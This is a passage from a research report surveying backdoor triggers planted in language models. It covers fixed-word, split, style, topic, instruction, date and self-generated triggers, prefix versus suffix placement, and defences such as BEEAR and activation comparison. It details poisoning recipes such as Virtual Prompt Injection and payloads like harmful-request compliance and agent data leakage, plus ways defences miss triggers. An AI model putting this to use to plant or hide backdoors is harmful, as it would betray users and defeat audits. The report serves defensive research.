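A model trained on a trigger phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" might learn to respond to the whole phrase or to only one distinctive word in it. If "ledger" never appears elsewhere in the training data, both rules fit the data equally well.

Raghuram and colleagues found that one word of a trigger phrase was much less effective than the whole phrase. Putting "tell me seriously" at the end of a review gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 99%, while "seriously" alone gave 21%, against about 10% for an unpoisoned model. Synonyms worked much better than fragments, so the model seems to have learned roughly what the phrase means. When the trigger was "Give your honest opinion.", replacing "honest" with "truthful", "sincere" or "candid" kept the ASR above 95% on one set of film reviews. With "candid", the ASR was only 74% on a second set and 67% on Amazon product reviews.

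Two trigger phrases can differ in how broadly they generalise to related strings, even with the same model family and training procedure. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) compares two such triggers. One contained a reference to an RFC, a type of internet standards document. The model reduced this trigger to the token "RFC" and responded to a broad range of similar references. For the other trigger, the model learned a longer feature that didn't depend on any single token, and it responded only to close variants. The narrower backdoor was also weaker, with a mean attack success rate (ASR) of 0.79 compared with 1.00. But it is worse for a defender, because testing related strings doesn't reveal it.

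Longer phrases generally seem to be more precise triggers. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) reports a test in which researchers poisoned a separate copy of Qwen3-8B for each candidate trigger. The payload was a call to an "oracle". Long phrases that resemble a formatted prompt, such as "You are a SQL expert...", produced the call 94 to 95% of the time, and inputs without them did so 0 to 18% of the time. Models trained on short medical phrases such as "mmHg, pulse" made the call on 28 to 29% of inputs without the phrase. This was close to the study's unconditional baseline of 32%, so the phrase hardly controlled the behaviour.

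The researchers think that length matters more than rarity, because the medical phrases are rare and still leak. But the long phrases also appear at predictable places in a prompt, which could make them easier to recognise, so the comparison doesn't isolate length. The researchers leave the cause to future work.

### Fragments of a trigger

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, tested fragments more systematically. They planted three triggers in each of two models. The payload was compliance with harmful requests. They then tried ten shortened versions of each trigger, such as "BadMag", "Magic" and "gic" for "BadMagic". The table gives the ASR in per cent, with the range across the ten fragments.

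| Planted trigger | Llama-2-7B, full trigger | Llama-2-7B, fragments | Qwen2.5-7B, full trigger | Qwen2.5-7B, fragments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadMagic | 70 | 32–66 | 50 | 6–48 |
| Discussing OpenAI | 66 | 36–70 | 38 | 22–44 |
| Current year: 2024 | 66 | 30–70 | 58 | 20–60 |

Many fragments of the trigger work, but the figures don't support Li, Han and colleagues' broader conclusion that a trigger's effect barely depends on its exact form. On Qwen2.5, "gic" had an ASR of 6%, compared with 50% for the full word. Every alternative was also a piece of the original trigger, so the test doesn't show whether unrelated words would work.

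The comparison also has no row for harmful requests without any trigger. In the BackdoorLLM benchmark, Llama-2-7B-Chat poisoned with a single trigger word complied with about 35% of harmful requests when the trigger was absent. That is slightly more than the 32% for "gic" on the same model in this comparison, so the weakest fragments may have no effect. Each figure in the comparison comes from 50 requests and has a margin of error of up to 14 points, which is enough to explain every case where a fragment appeared to work better than the full trigger.

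The training data may explain some of the imprecision. Li, Han and colleagues describe inserting the trigger into every harmful request they trained on, so no example taught the model to refuse a request that contained only a fragment of the trigger, or none of it. Souly and colleagues did include untriggered requests with refusals, and their model seldom mistook a similar phrase for the trigger.

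### Triggers split into parts

An attacker can also split a trigger into parts. The capital-cities model might then agree with a wrong guess only if "quartz" appears in the standing instructions and "ledger" in the user's question. Each word can look ordinary on its own. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) describes the Composite Backdoor Attack, which places several keys in different components of a prompt and activates only when all are present. The parts can also arrive in different messages. *You Are the Trigger* (2026), a study of speaker-activated backdoors, cites work by Tong and colleagues (2024) that spreads small strings across a conversation.

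To learn the combination, the model needs training examples that contain only some of the parts and have a normal response. If the parts always appear together, the model can rely on whichever is easiest to detect, which makes the trigger no more precise than a single word.

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) measures the benefit of combining words, using triggers of one to five words. The payload makes an agent use its tools to leak the user's data. The ASR was above 94% in every configuration and rose with the number of words. The table shows the percentage of 5,000 general-purpose requests from Alpaca on which the backdoor fired.

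| Model | 1 word | 2 words | 3 words | 5 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Mistral-12B | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Most of the improvement comes from the second word. But Alpaca requests cover many subjects, and few are likely to come close to matching the trigger. A harder test would use requests from the same field that contain all but one of the trigger words.

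### Styles and sentence structures

A style trigger is a way of writing rather than an inserted string. The capital-cities model might agree with any guess phrased in mock-Shakespearean English, such as "Methinks Peru's capital be Quito". It has to recognise the style from many small signs, none of which has to be present. Hughes and colleagues planted a style trigger by rewriting whole requests in Gen-Z slang.

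A syntactic trigger is a sentence structure. Raghuram and colleagues mention changing a sentence from the active to the passive voice. With that trigger, the model would correct a user who asks "Did Peru choose Quito as its capital?" but agree with one who asks "Was Quito chosen by Peru as its capital?" The two questions have almost the same words and meaning, so the model has to respond to the grammar.

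Das and colleagues use "syntactically-triggered" for backdoors that respond to particular tokens, which this report calls fixed-string triggers. A defence that succeeds against these backdoors may never have been tested against a trigger made of sentence structure.

There is much less evidence about how precisely backdoors respond to styles and structures than to words. Style varies by degree, since a user may write one slang word or ten. Hughes and colleagues measure false activation on the same standard requests without the trigger, and these aren't written in slang. A low false-trigger rate on them can't show whether the backdoor would also respond to casual spelling or other informal writing. Anyone who naturally writes in the trigger style, or uses a trigger structure as common as the passive, would set off the backdoor without knowing it.

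### Topics and named entities

A semantic trigger is a topic that activates the backdoor however the user phrases it. For example, the capital-cities model might agree with wrong guesses about South American countries but correct wrong guesses about all others. The model already learned in pretraining that Peru and Bolivia are in South America, so fine-tuning only has to connect that knowledge to the payload.

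The standard method is Virtual Prompt Injection, from Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*. As Das and colleagues describe it, the attacker prepares the data in three steps:

1. Collect questions about the chosen topic and add an explicit instruction to each, here "agree with whatever the user suggests". This is the virtual prompt.
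2. Have a capable model answer these extended questions.
3. Delete the instruction and pair each original question with the answer it produced.

A model trained on these pairs behaves on that topic as if its prompt included the instruction. The poisoned data consists of ordinary questions with slanted answers. Every user who raises the topic activates the backdoor, which suits an attacker who wants to influence opinion.

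Yan and colleagues tested two payloads, slanted sentiment and inserted code. They expected a topic's complexity to affect how well a model infers the topic's boundary from the poisoned examples, but did not study this systematically. Das and colleagues later ran more than 1,000 evaluations of token and topic triggers that slant a model's opinions. Both types worked, but topic triggers were generally better at making the model negative about a subject, and it was hard to make the model positive with either type.

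The name "VPI" no longer always means a topic trigger. Li, Han and colleagues use it for the fixed phrase "Discussing OpenAI", which they insert into requests that may have nothing to do with OpenAI. A defence that removes this backdoor has worked against a phrase but could still fail against a real topic trigger.

A backdoor trained on one topic can also be activated by related topics. Hughes and colleagues trained models to comply with harmful requests that contained one of several expressions for Joe Biden, such as "POTUS Joe", and tested them with the plain name "Joe Biden", which never appeared in training. On Llama-3.1-8B, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also activated the backdoor, with an ASR of up to 97%. The model had apparently learned something closer to "prominent US politician" as the trigger. The clean-paired examples were the same requests with no name, so the model had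 no examples of refusing a request that named another politician, from which it could have learned to respond only to Biden.

The 97% figure overstates the leak. Hughes and colleagues also tried random tokens on Llama-3.1-8B backdoored with this payload, and the median token had an ASR of 53%. Any added word might therefore have produced about half of the success with the other politicians' names. But the names stood out on an internal measure that the researchers use to separate planted triggers from random strings, so some of the leak is probably real.

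The backdoor against one named businessman almost never fired without the trigger. It may be as precise as this suggests, but the measure couldn't detect whether the hostility had spread to other people. The judge counts only negativity towards that man, and only in responses that discuss him, so a model that had become hostile to every businessman would still score close to zero on questions about other people.

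### Instructions

Even an ordinary instruction can be a trigger. The capital-cities model might agree with wrong guesses whenever the user asks for a short answer. It would have to treat "be brief", "one word, please" and "under 20 tokens" as the same request.

In *Watch Out for Your Guidance on Generation!*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests when the prompt limits the length of the response. They chose poisoned examples with widely varied wordings so that the model would learn to respond to the length limit itself rather than to one way of phrasing it. The attack success rate rose steeply with the poison rate, which was measured against a base of 2,000 training examples.

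| Model | 0.5% poison | 1% | 3% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 15.4 | 57.5 | 85.3 | 92.9 | 94.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8.2 | 38.1 | 75.3 | 84.2 | 91.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 26.0 | 59.8 | 91.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 |

Two earlier attacks, which rely on fixed triggers, had success rates of at most 57.2% when He et al. tested them with the same variety of instructions. Limits on sentences or paragraphs and requests for French or the active voice also worked as triggers.

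Without an instruction about length, the ASR stayed below 4% at a poison rate of 5%. The model had clearly learned a condition, but this result gives little evidence of how broad that condition is. Requests for a "clear" or "simple" answer would test this better. Users often limit the length of responses, partly because providers charge by the token, so many would meet the condition by accident. With this payload, they would notice nothing unless they also asked for something harmful.

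### Dates and events

With a date trigger, the capital-cities model might answer correctly until the prompt gives the year as 2027. Many applications insert the current date into the prompt automatically. In those applications, the backdoor would stay inactive until 2027 and then activate for every user.

A model can appear to have learned a date when it has learned only the words around it. In experiments by Li, Han and colleagues, the trigger "Current year: 2024" had an ASR of 66% on Llama-2 and 58% on Qwen2.5. The fragment "Current year:", without a year, had ASRs of 58% and 60%, respectively. These backdoors would presumably have responded to any year, because the training data never required the model to use the number.

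Hughes and colleagues avoid this by adding "the year is 2026" to the clean prompts and "the year is 2027" to the poisoned ones, so only the year predicts the payload. This makes the trigger precise but may also make it harder to learn, which could be why a similar year backdoor tested by Bowen and colleagues failed in most of the OpenAI models.

An event can act as a trigger even if the text gives no date. For example, a model might change its behaviour when a user mentions the winner of an election held after its training data ends. The model would have to detect that the text describes something absent from its training data, and it could easily misclassify an invented story or an obscure fact as a recent event. Hughes and colleagues consider triggers that depend on a model's awareness of its situation more dangerous than the ones they planted, but did not test any.

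The trigger may be something done to the model rather than something in the input. *You Are the Trigger* cites work by Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) in which fine-tuning the model activates the backdoor, so a defender who searches for suspicious text would not find the trigger.

### Text the model wrote earlier

In a conversation, the model's input includes its own earlier responses, which can contain the trigger. The capital-cities model might describe a volcano as "dormant" in one answer and then agree with a wrong guess in the next, even though the user never typed the word. Zhang and colleagues call this an answer-side backdoor. They used "dormant" as the trigger and compliance with harmful requests as the payload.

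Their training examples are two-turn conversations in matched pairs. The conversations in each pair share a harmless first question and a harmful second request. In one, the first answer contains "dormant" and the model complies with the second request. In the other, the first answer is nearly identical but lacks the word, and the model refuses. The questions have little to do with the word, so the user's text doesn't predict whether the model complies. At a poison rate of 5%, the 1,000 training examples consist of 50 pairs and 900 ordinary conversations. The researchers trained the model for 14 epochs.

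In the test, the models wrote their own first answers to questions meant to elicit the trigger word. The ASR was between 84% and 100% across four models and poison rates of 5, 10 and 20%. For two other trigger words, "innate" and "recessive", it was between 73% and 100%.

These figures count only conversations in which the word appeared. For "dormant", that was 22 to 65% of conversations. For Gemma-7B at a poison rate of 5%, the ASR was 100%, but the word appeared in only 22% of conversations, so about 22% of all conversations would have ended in compliance. Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker would do much better by choosing the first question carefully. Five hand-picked questions, each asked 40 times, elicited the word every time in every model. The ASR is therefore a fair estimate of what a deliberate attacker could achieve, though this estimate combines results from two separate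 tests.

The matched pairs made the backdoor fairly precise. After an ordinary first exchange, the models refused 96 to 100% of harmful requests. In a harder test, where the first question invited the trigger word but the model didn't use it, they refused 83 to 100%. Gemma at 5% poison complied with 17% of harmful requests in these cases, compared with 1% after an ordinary exchange. Related words or the subject of the first answer may have partly activated the backdoor. The test set for that comparison had only about 100 conversations.

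An ordinary user is unlikely to activate this backdoor. "Dormant" appears in 0.02% to 0.19% of exchanges in the three collections, and the payload also requires a harmful request afterwards. If the trigger were a more common word and the payload affected harmless questions, the backdoor would affect many more people.

### Comparison of the types

The percentages in the table allow only a rough comparison of the types, because the studies used different payloads and different untriggered inputs.

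| Trigger | Visibility in the training data | Precision | Accidental activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | An odd word that keeps recurring | Good on unrelated text, but fragments can work | Very rare |
| Common word | Looks ordinary, though it recurs with the payload | Depends on how many clean uses the data contain | Frequent: "python" is in about 1 exchange in 25 |
| Phrase | A repeated string, obvious if the wording is strange | False-trigger rates of 0–29% on Qwen3-8B; synonyms can work | Rare for long or strange phrases |
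| Split trigger | Each part can look ordinary | 0.1–0.3% false activation on unrelated requests with two or more words | Rare if the model has learned the combination |
| Style | No repeated string | Little evidence, and no sharp boundary | Anyone who writes in that style |
| Sentence structure | No repeated string | Little evidence | Frequent if the structure is common |
| Topic or named entity | Normal questions with slanted answers | Can leak to related subjects | Everyone who raises the subject |
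| Instruction | Ordinary requests in varied wording | Below 4% without the instruction; the boundary is uncertain | Frequent |
| Date | A repeated phrase or number | Poor unless the clean examples contain other dates | Everyone after the date, if the software supplies it |
| Event | No repeated string | Little evidence; fiction could be mistaken for news | Everyone who mentions the event |
| The model's own earlier text | A word that recurs in responses and not in users' messages | 0–4% compliance after ordinary exchanges, up to 17% after related ones | Below 0.2% of exchanges for "dormant" |

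## Suffix triggers and the effect of position

A suffix trigger comes after the user's request, and a prefix trigger comes before it. In Khilar's example, the prefix trigger "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question about a capital city. It would be a suffix trigger if the attacker had put it after the question in the training data. An attacker can also put the trigger at a random point in each poisoned example.

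A defender needs to know both whether a trigger trained in one position also works in another and whether a defence built for one position protects against triggers in another. Most experiments test only one of these.

### Why position could matter

Nearly all current chat models are decoder-only, which means that when they process a token they can use the tokens before it but not the ones after it. Write h_i(p) for the model's internal representation of the i-th token of a prompt p, at any layer. If a request x has n tokens and a trigger t follows it, then

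h_i(x + t) = h_i(x) for i = 1, …, n

A suffix trigger can't change how the model represents the request, because it can affect only its own tokens and those after it, usually a few formatting tokens and then the response. A prefix trigger comes before the request and can change the representation of every token in it.

Prefix triggers might therefore be stronger, but suffix triggers may have advantages too. They sit next to the response, and the model has already processed the request when it reaches them, so it can combine "trigger" and "harmful request" in one place. These are conflicting theoretical arguments, not experimental results. However, the equation does imply that a monitor that examines only the representations of the request's own tokens can't detect a suffix trigger.

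The training data may matter more than the architecture. If every poisoned example has the trigger at the end, the rules "respond to this phrase" and "respond to this phrase at the end" fit the data equally well. Clean-paired examples don't distinguish between the two rules, because they don't contain the trigger.

### Testing a trigger in its trained position

In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) make the cleanest comparison of prefix and suffix triggers. They fine-tuned four copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat on 107 harmful requests. About half had a trigger and a harmful answer, and the rest had no trigger and a refusal. The trigger was either "SUDO" (two tokens) or a 12-token nonsense phrase. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent on 120 new harmful requests, with the trigger in its trained position and GPT-4 as the judge.

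| Trigger | Prefix | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 80.0 | 75.8 |
| 12 tokens | 76.7 | 83.3 |

The prefix did slightly better with the short trigger and the suffix with the long one. Each figure has a margin of error of 7 or 8 points, so neither difference is clear. Without the trigger, the ASR was 2.5% or less for all four models. At least for this model and payload, the two positions work about equally well.

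Rando and Tramèr always put their trigger at the end of the prompt. They tried six strings besides "SUDO", including a single dollar sign and a row of question marks, and all corrupted the reward model to a similar degree. A suffix trigger evidently doesn't need particular wording, but this experiment can't show whether the same strings would have worked as prefixes.

The ToxScreen benchmark should eventually provide better evidence. Hughes and colleagues planted the word "pls" and the expressions for Joe Biden as prefixes, as suffixes and at random points. None of the five other benchmarks they compare with ToxScreen varies the position. However, they report only the strongest backdoor for each payload and model, so their results don't show which position worked best. In a companion post, Hughes, Xing and colleagues give results for suffix triggers alone. With the refusal payload, both suffixes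 reached an ASR in the high nineties on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. Anyone could use the released models to compare the positions.

### Moving a trigger after training

Raghuram and colleagues trained a separate model for each of four trigger positions and tested every model with the trigger in all four. They used the film-review classifier, and their trigger was the phrase "tell me seriously", which they added to 5% of the positive reviews. The table gives the percentage of negative reviews that the model called positive when the trigger was added. Without poisoning, this was about 10%.

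| Trained position | Tested at end | Tested at start | Tested at random point | Tested after 10th word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End | 99 | 68 | 35 | 42 |
| Start | 92 | 93 | 44 | 47 |
| Random point | 70 | 69 | 64 | 67 |
| After 10th word | 97 | 96 | 83 | 85 |

On short reviews, moving a trigger from the end, where it was trained, to the start lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 31 points, and moving it into the middle lowered ASR by about twice as much. On full-length reviews from another site, the same model's ASR was 73% with the trigger at the end, 26% at the start and 14% at a random point. The move to the start may have lowered ASR more on these reviews because the trigger moved further, but the model was trained only on short reviews, so the change in the type of text could also explain the difference.

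Placing the phrase at random positions in training gave nearly the same ASR at every test position, as one would expect if the model had learned to respond to the phrase wherever it appeared. The backdoor was weaker, apparently because the phrase often interrupted a sentence. When Raghuram and colleagues moved the phrase to the nearest sentence boundary in both training and testing, the ASR at random positions rose from 64% to 97%.

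Unlike a decoder-only model, the classifier, FLAN-T5, has an encoder that processes the whole input in both directions, so a phrase at the end can change how the model represents everything before it. The equation above therefore doesn't apply, but position still had a large effect. Evidently, training data alone can make a model respond more to a trigger in one position than in another.

In their study of trigger fragments, Li, Han and colleagues also tested trigger position in two decoder-only chat models. They added each planted trigger to the same 50 harmful requests at the start, at the end or at a random point in the middle. The VPI trigger is again the fixed phrase "Discussing OpenAI". The table gives the ASR in per cent, with approximate 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

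| Model and attack | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, BadNets | 70 (56–81) | 68 (54–79) | 56 (42–69) |
| Llama-2-7B, VPI | 66 (52–78) | 60 (46–72) | 18 (10–31) |
| Llama-2-7B, Sleeper | 66 (52–78) | 66 (52–78) | 64 (50–76) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BadNets | 50 (37–63) | 34 (22–48) | 46 (33–60) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, VPI | 38 (26–52) | 44 (31–58) | 18 (10–31) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Sleeper | 58 (44–71) | 34 (22–48) | 48 (35–61) |

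Li, Han and colleagues conclude that position has a minimal effect and describe the variation for the VPI suffix as negligible. This fits the Sleeper trigger on Llama-2, where results for the three positions differ by at most two points. It is also compatible with BadNets on Llama-2, where the 14-point drop from start to end could be due to chance. But 50 requests are too few to show that position doesn't matter, because the true drop for BadNets could be as large as 33 points.

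The conclusion doesn't fit VPI. When the trigger moved from the start to the end, the ASR fell by 48 points on Llama-2 (plausible range for the true drop: 31 to 65) and by 20 points on Qwen2.5 (3 to 37). The Sleeper trigger also seems to have been less effective in the middle on Qwen2.5.

The trigger "Discussing OpenAI" may not have activated the backdoor at all when it was placed at the end of the request. Its attack success rate on Llama-2 was 18%, while a similarly poisoned model in the BackdoorLLM benchmark reached about 35% without any trigger.

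The 18% still doesn't show that suffix triggers are weak, because Li, Han and colleagues don't state where they put the triggers when they trained the models for this experiment. In a later test, they planted "BadMagic" by editing the model's weights and inserted the word at random points between sentences, but they give no position for the other two triggers. If "Discussing OpenAI" came at the start of the poisoned examples, the 18% would reflect a loss from moving the trigger, like the losses in the film-review experiment.

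This explanation is more likely, because Zeng and colleagues got strong suffix backdoors in the same Llama-2 model by training with the trigger at the end. The Sleeper trigger may also have stayed strong because it appeared in more varied positions during training. Testing this properly would require an experiment on a decoder-only chat model that covers every combination of training and test positions, as Raghuram and colleagues did on their classifier, and also includes requests without a trigger.

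### Whether a defence covers other positions

Zeng and colleagues tested whether a defence built for suffix triggers also works on a prefix trigger. The defence searches for a suffix that makes the model comply with many harmful requests, then trains the model to refuse when that suffix is present. They applied it to the two models with the 12-token trigger, searching for suffixes of 3 or 12 tokens. For comparison, they applied their own method, BEEAR, which disturbs the model's internal representations instead of searching for a suffix. The table gives the ASR in per cent, again with GPT-4 as the judge.

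| Defence | Trigger trained as suffix | Trigger trained as prefix |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 76.7 |
| Search for a 3-token suffix | 55.0 | 78.3 |
| Search for a 12-token suffix | 3.3 | 71.7 |
| BEEAR | 4.2 | 7.5 |

The 12-token search almost eliminated the suffix backdoor but left the prefix backdoor nearly intact, although the trigger phrase, payload and base model were the same. The defence also depended on the length of the trigger, since the 3-token search reduced the attack success rate by only about a third even when it searched the right position. A defender who tested this method only on suffix triggers of a known length would greatly overestimate its protection.

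BEEAR worked with the trigger in either position, probably because it acts on the last few tokens of the prompt. A decoder-only model computes the first token of its response from its representation of the last prompt token. A trigger anywhere in the prompt has to alter that representation to change the first token, so a defence that acts there can work without information about the trigger's position.

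These results come from one trigger phrase in one model, and Zeng and colleagues didn't test whether a search for prefixes can find a suffix backdoor. That matters for the pruning defence of Li, Han and colleagues, which begins by searching for trigger-like strings only at the start of the prompt, because they had concluded that position hardly matters. They don't report separate results for triggers trained as suffixes, so it isn't clear that the defence works against them.

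Other methods also assume a position for the trigger. Hughes and colleagues test about 24,000 candidate tokens on each model, always in the position where they trained the trigger. A real defender wouldn't know that position and would have to repeat the search for each plausible one. Hughes and colleagues also point out that Bullwinkel and colleagues' (2026) method for extracting poisoned examples from a model's weights assumes a single fixed phrase at the start of every prompt.

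### The competition to find planted suffixes

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a public competition that researchers at ETH Zurich held in 2024 to find suffix triggers. The organisers fine-tuned five copies of Llama-2-7B with human feedback and gave each a different suffix trigger that makes the model comply with harmful requests. They poisoned 25% of the data to make the backdoors strong. The triggers ranged from readable phrases such as "ILoveAppleJuice" to a jumble of digits and punctuation.

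For each model, contestants had to submit a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made the responses as harmful as possible when appended to every question. A reward model trained on unpoisoned data gave lower scores to more harmful responses. The contestants therefore knew the trigger's position, payload and approximate length. A month before the deadline, they also learned that no trigger contained a space and that some were readable in English.

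Twelve teams submitted valid entries. Summed over the five models, the average score was 12.0 with no suffix and −37.7 with the planted triggers. TML won with −33.4, followed by Kryštof Mitka with −29.7 and the third team with −20.4. Five teams still had positive totals, so the task was hard even with so much information.

The two best entries relied on all five models having the same base model. A language model represents each token in its vocabulary by a list of numbers, called an embedding, which training adjusts. The tokens of a trigger occur unusually often in the poisoned data, so their embeddings should change more in the model with that trigger than in the other four. TML compared the models and narrowed about 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62 candidates for four of the models, and to 480 for the fifth.

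Mitka used a similar comparison and recovered the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly. For another model, the only tokens that stood out were "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real". He guessed that "Global" and "ing" were missing and submitted "GlobalWarmingIsReal", which matched the planted trigger except for its final exclamation mark.

Rando and colleagues acknowledge that a defender is unlikely to have several models that share the same starting embeddings but were poisoned differently. The competition therefore shows that people can recover a planted suffix when they have more help than a defender is likely to have. It gives no evidence about finding a trigger whose position is unknown.

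### Planted suffixes and adversarial suffixes

One result from the competition shows how easily a search for a planted suffix can find an adversarial one instead, which exploits a weakness that nobody planted. On the model with the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice", the planted phrase gave an average score of −5.2, where lower is better. TML submitted a string that scored better, at −7.1, although it shared no tokens with the planted trigger. The team had found it by looking for tokens that made the model's usual refusal message less likely.

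Only one other submission beat a planted trigger, on the same model. Rando and colleagues regard planted triggers as a strong upper bound on how badly a model can be made to behave. But a weaker string can also mislead a defender. On the first model, even random strings lowered the average score from 2.8 to −0.5, while the planted trigger lowered it to −12.1.

Searches can return adversarial suffixes instead of the planted trigger because they look for any string that produces the payload. If the payload is compliance with harmful requests, many adversarial suffixes also produce it. The gradient searches of Hughes and colleagues, which use the model's own internal calculations to choose better tokens, kept finding generic adversarial suffixes and never found a planted trigger. Poisoning adds to the problem because it tends to make a model easier to jailbreak in general. In one of their poisoned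 models, which classifies requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens changed the answer to "safe", so a high ASR in that model is almost no evidence that a particular token is the trigger.

The strings found by Li, Han and colleagues' search are a similar case. Most were garbled and had no apparent connection to the planted triggers, but their average ASR was within about two points of the planted triggers' on four of the five models and within three on the fifth. The researchers take this as confirmation that their detection method works. However, the same search might also find effective strings in an unpoisoned model. If so, they would be ordinary adversarial suffixes (or prefixes, given where the search puts them) and not evidence of a backdoor.

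The distinction matters most to an auditor checking whether somebody tampered with a model. The auditor often has no clean copy to compare it with, so Hughes and colleagues looked for a difference inside the suspect model itself. They measured how strongly the model's refusal signal depends on the weights that normally produce it. Planted triggers tended to weaken this dependence sharply, while most adversarial strings produced the payload without weakening it as much. In the companion post, they report that a search using this measure recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for the gradient searches.

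## What a trigger changes inside the model

BEEAR worked on both prefix and suffix triggers because it acts on the model's internal representations rather than searching for a string. Such a defence can protect against unfamiliar triggers only if different triggers change those representations in similar ways. Researchers test this by comparing activations on the same input with and without a trigger, and by altering parts of the network to find which ones the payload depends on.

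### Trigger-Activated Change

A language model keeps a list of numbers, often several thousand long, for each token, and every layer adds to those numbers. The layer's attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and its MLP, a small network that works on one token at a time, transforms the result. The activation h_ℓ(x) is the list after layer ℓ for the input x. Researchers usually take it at the last token of the prompt.

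Activations also depend on the subject and wording of the prompt. To isolate the trigger's effect, Iwahana and colleagues subtract the activation without the trigger from the activation with it:

Δh_ℓ(x, t) = h_ℓ(g(x, t)) − h_ℓ(x)

The average of these differences over a dataset D is the Trigger-Activated Change (TAC), a measure they take from Zheng and colleagues (2022):

TAC_ℓ(t) = (1/|D|) Σ Δh_ℓ(x, t), summed over the inputs x in D

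They then compare two triggers by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the two changes divided by the product of their lengths:

sim_ℓ(t₁, t₂) = TAC_ℓ(t₁) · TAC_ℓ(t₂) / (‖TAC_ℓ(t₁)‖ ‖TAC_ℓ(t₂)‖)

A value of 1 means that the triggers push the activations in the same direction, and 0 means that the directions are perpendicular.

Suppose a layer has only three numbers. Adding "Quartz ledger:" to a question about Peru changes them from (1, 0, 2) to (3, 4, 3), and adding it to a question about Bolivia changes them from (0, 1, 1) to (4, 5, 0). The differences are (2, 4, 1) and (4, 4, −1), so their average, the TAC, is (3, 4, 0). The third number cancels out because it rose by 1 for one question and fell by 1 for the other. If the TAC of a second trigger, "petrichor", is (4, 3, 0), the similarity is (12 + 12 + 0) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. With a TAC of (0, 3, 4), it would be 12/25 = 0.48. Doubling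 either trigger's TAC wouldn't affect the similarity, so a weak trigger can be very similar to a strong one.

Two random directions in a layer with 4,096 numbers would typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero. But Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, warn that late-layer activations tend to point in similar directions whatever the input, which inflates cosine similarity. Subtracting one activation from the other removes what they have in common, but may not remove all of this inflation, so a high similarity should be judged against a baseline other than zero.

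### How similar different triggers are

In June 2026, Iwahana and colleagues measured TAC similarity for six triggers of three types. The fixed strings were "BadMagic" and a long run of random letters. The styles were those of the Bible and Shakespeare. The syntactic triggers were a sentence that opens with a subordinate clause and a question that opens with a word such as "how" or "when". All six had the same payload, compliance with harmful requests. The researchers planted two triggers in each model and averaged the changes over 50 examples.

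In the lower layers, the similarity varied with the trigger types. From the middle layers onward, it was 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same type and 0.6 to 0.8 for two of different types, such as a fixed string and a style.

The result for triggers of different types is more informative, because triggers of the same type can resemble each other on the surface. For example, a model might respond to both Biblical and Shakespearean English by detecting archaic English. A random string and a Shakespearean style share very little except the payload.

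If two changes have a cosine similarity of 0.6 to 0.8, the share of one change's squared length that lies along the other is the square of the cosine, or 36% to 64%. The rest is specific to the trigger. A defence that blocked only the shared direction might therefore leave a substantial part of the second trigger's effect in place.

Training both backdoors together may also have led the model to use one mechanism for both. An attacker's backdoor and one that a defender adds later might have less in common.

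### Whether similar responses explain the similarity

Two triggers that make a model comply with the same request often produce similar responses. The activations could therefore be similar only because the model is about to write similar text, even if the triggers work differently. Iwahana and colleagues raise this objection and test it in two ways on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using "BadMagic" and the random string.

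One test used only requests to which the two triggers produced clearly different responses, such as a description of a program for one trigger and computer code for the other. The TAC similarity remained high in the middle and later layers. However, only four of 99 requests qualified, and in the example given, the model complied with both versions. The test varied the content of the response more than the payload, so the similarity may still reflect a general readiness to comply.

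The other test compared the two planted triggers with an adversarial suffix, using 16 requests on which all three produced nearly equivalent responses. The triggers' effects inside the model were still more similar to each other than to the suffix's, especially in the middle and later layers. This is better evidence that similar responses don't fully explain the similarity between the triggers, and it gives a baseline for judging their cosine similarity.

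But both planted triggers in this test were meaningless strings, and the model had learned them together. Iwahana and colleagues didn't repeat the test with one string trigger and one style trigger, so for triggers of different types, similar responses could still account for much of the 0.6 to 0.8.

### Following a trigger through the layers

Comparing activations shows what changes along with the payload, but not what causes it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies a backdoor that makes a model answer in French. It warns that a late-layer feature can score highly because it helps produce the French text, even when altering the feature doesn't control the backdoor.

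Activation patching tests for causes. Researchers run the model on a triggered prompt and save its activations. They then run it on a version in which noise or a fake trigger replaces the real one, and put back one saved activation. If the payload returns, that activation carried information it needed. For a payload that switches from English to French, the model's preference for French can be scored as LD, the average score of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English tokens. The effect of the patch is then

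Recovery = (LD_patched − LD_without) / (LD_with − LD_without) × 100%

If LD is 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 without it, a patch that raises LD from −0.9 to 3.1 has a recovery of 4.0/6.4 = 62.5%.

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to Gaperon, a family of models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Gaperon's developers had planted harmless triggers in the pretraining text. One three-word Latin phrase after an English text switches the model to French, and another switches it to German. The real triggers became distinguishable from fake Latin phrases of the same length 7.5% to 25% of the way through the layers.

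Kulumba and colleagues, from the same research group, traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model, which has 32 layers:

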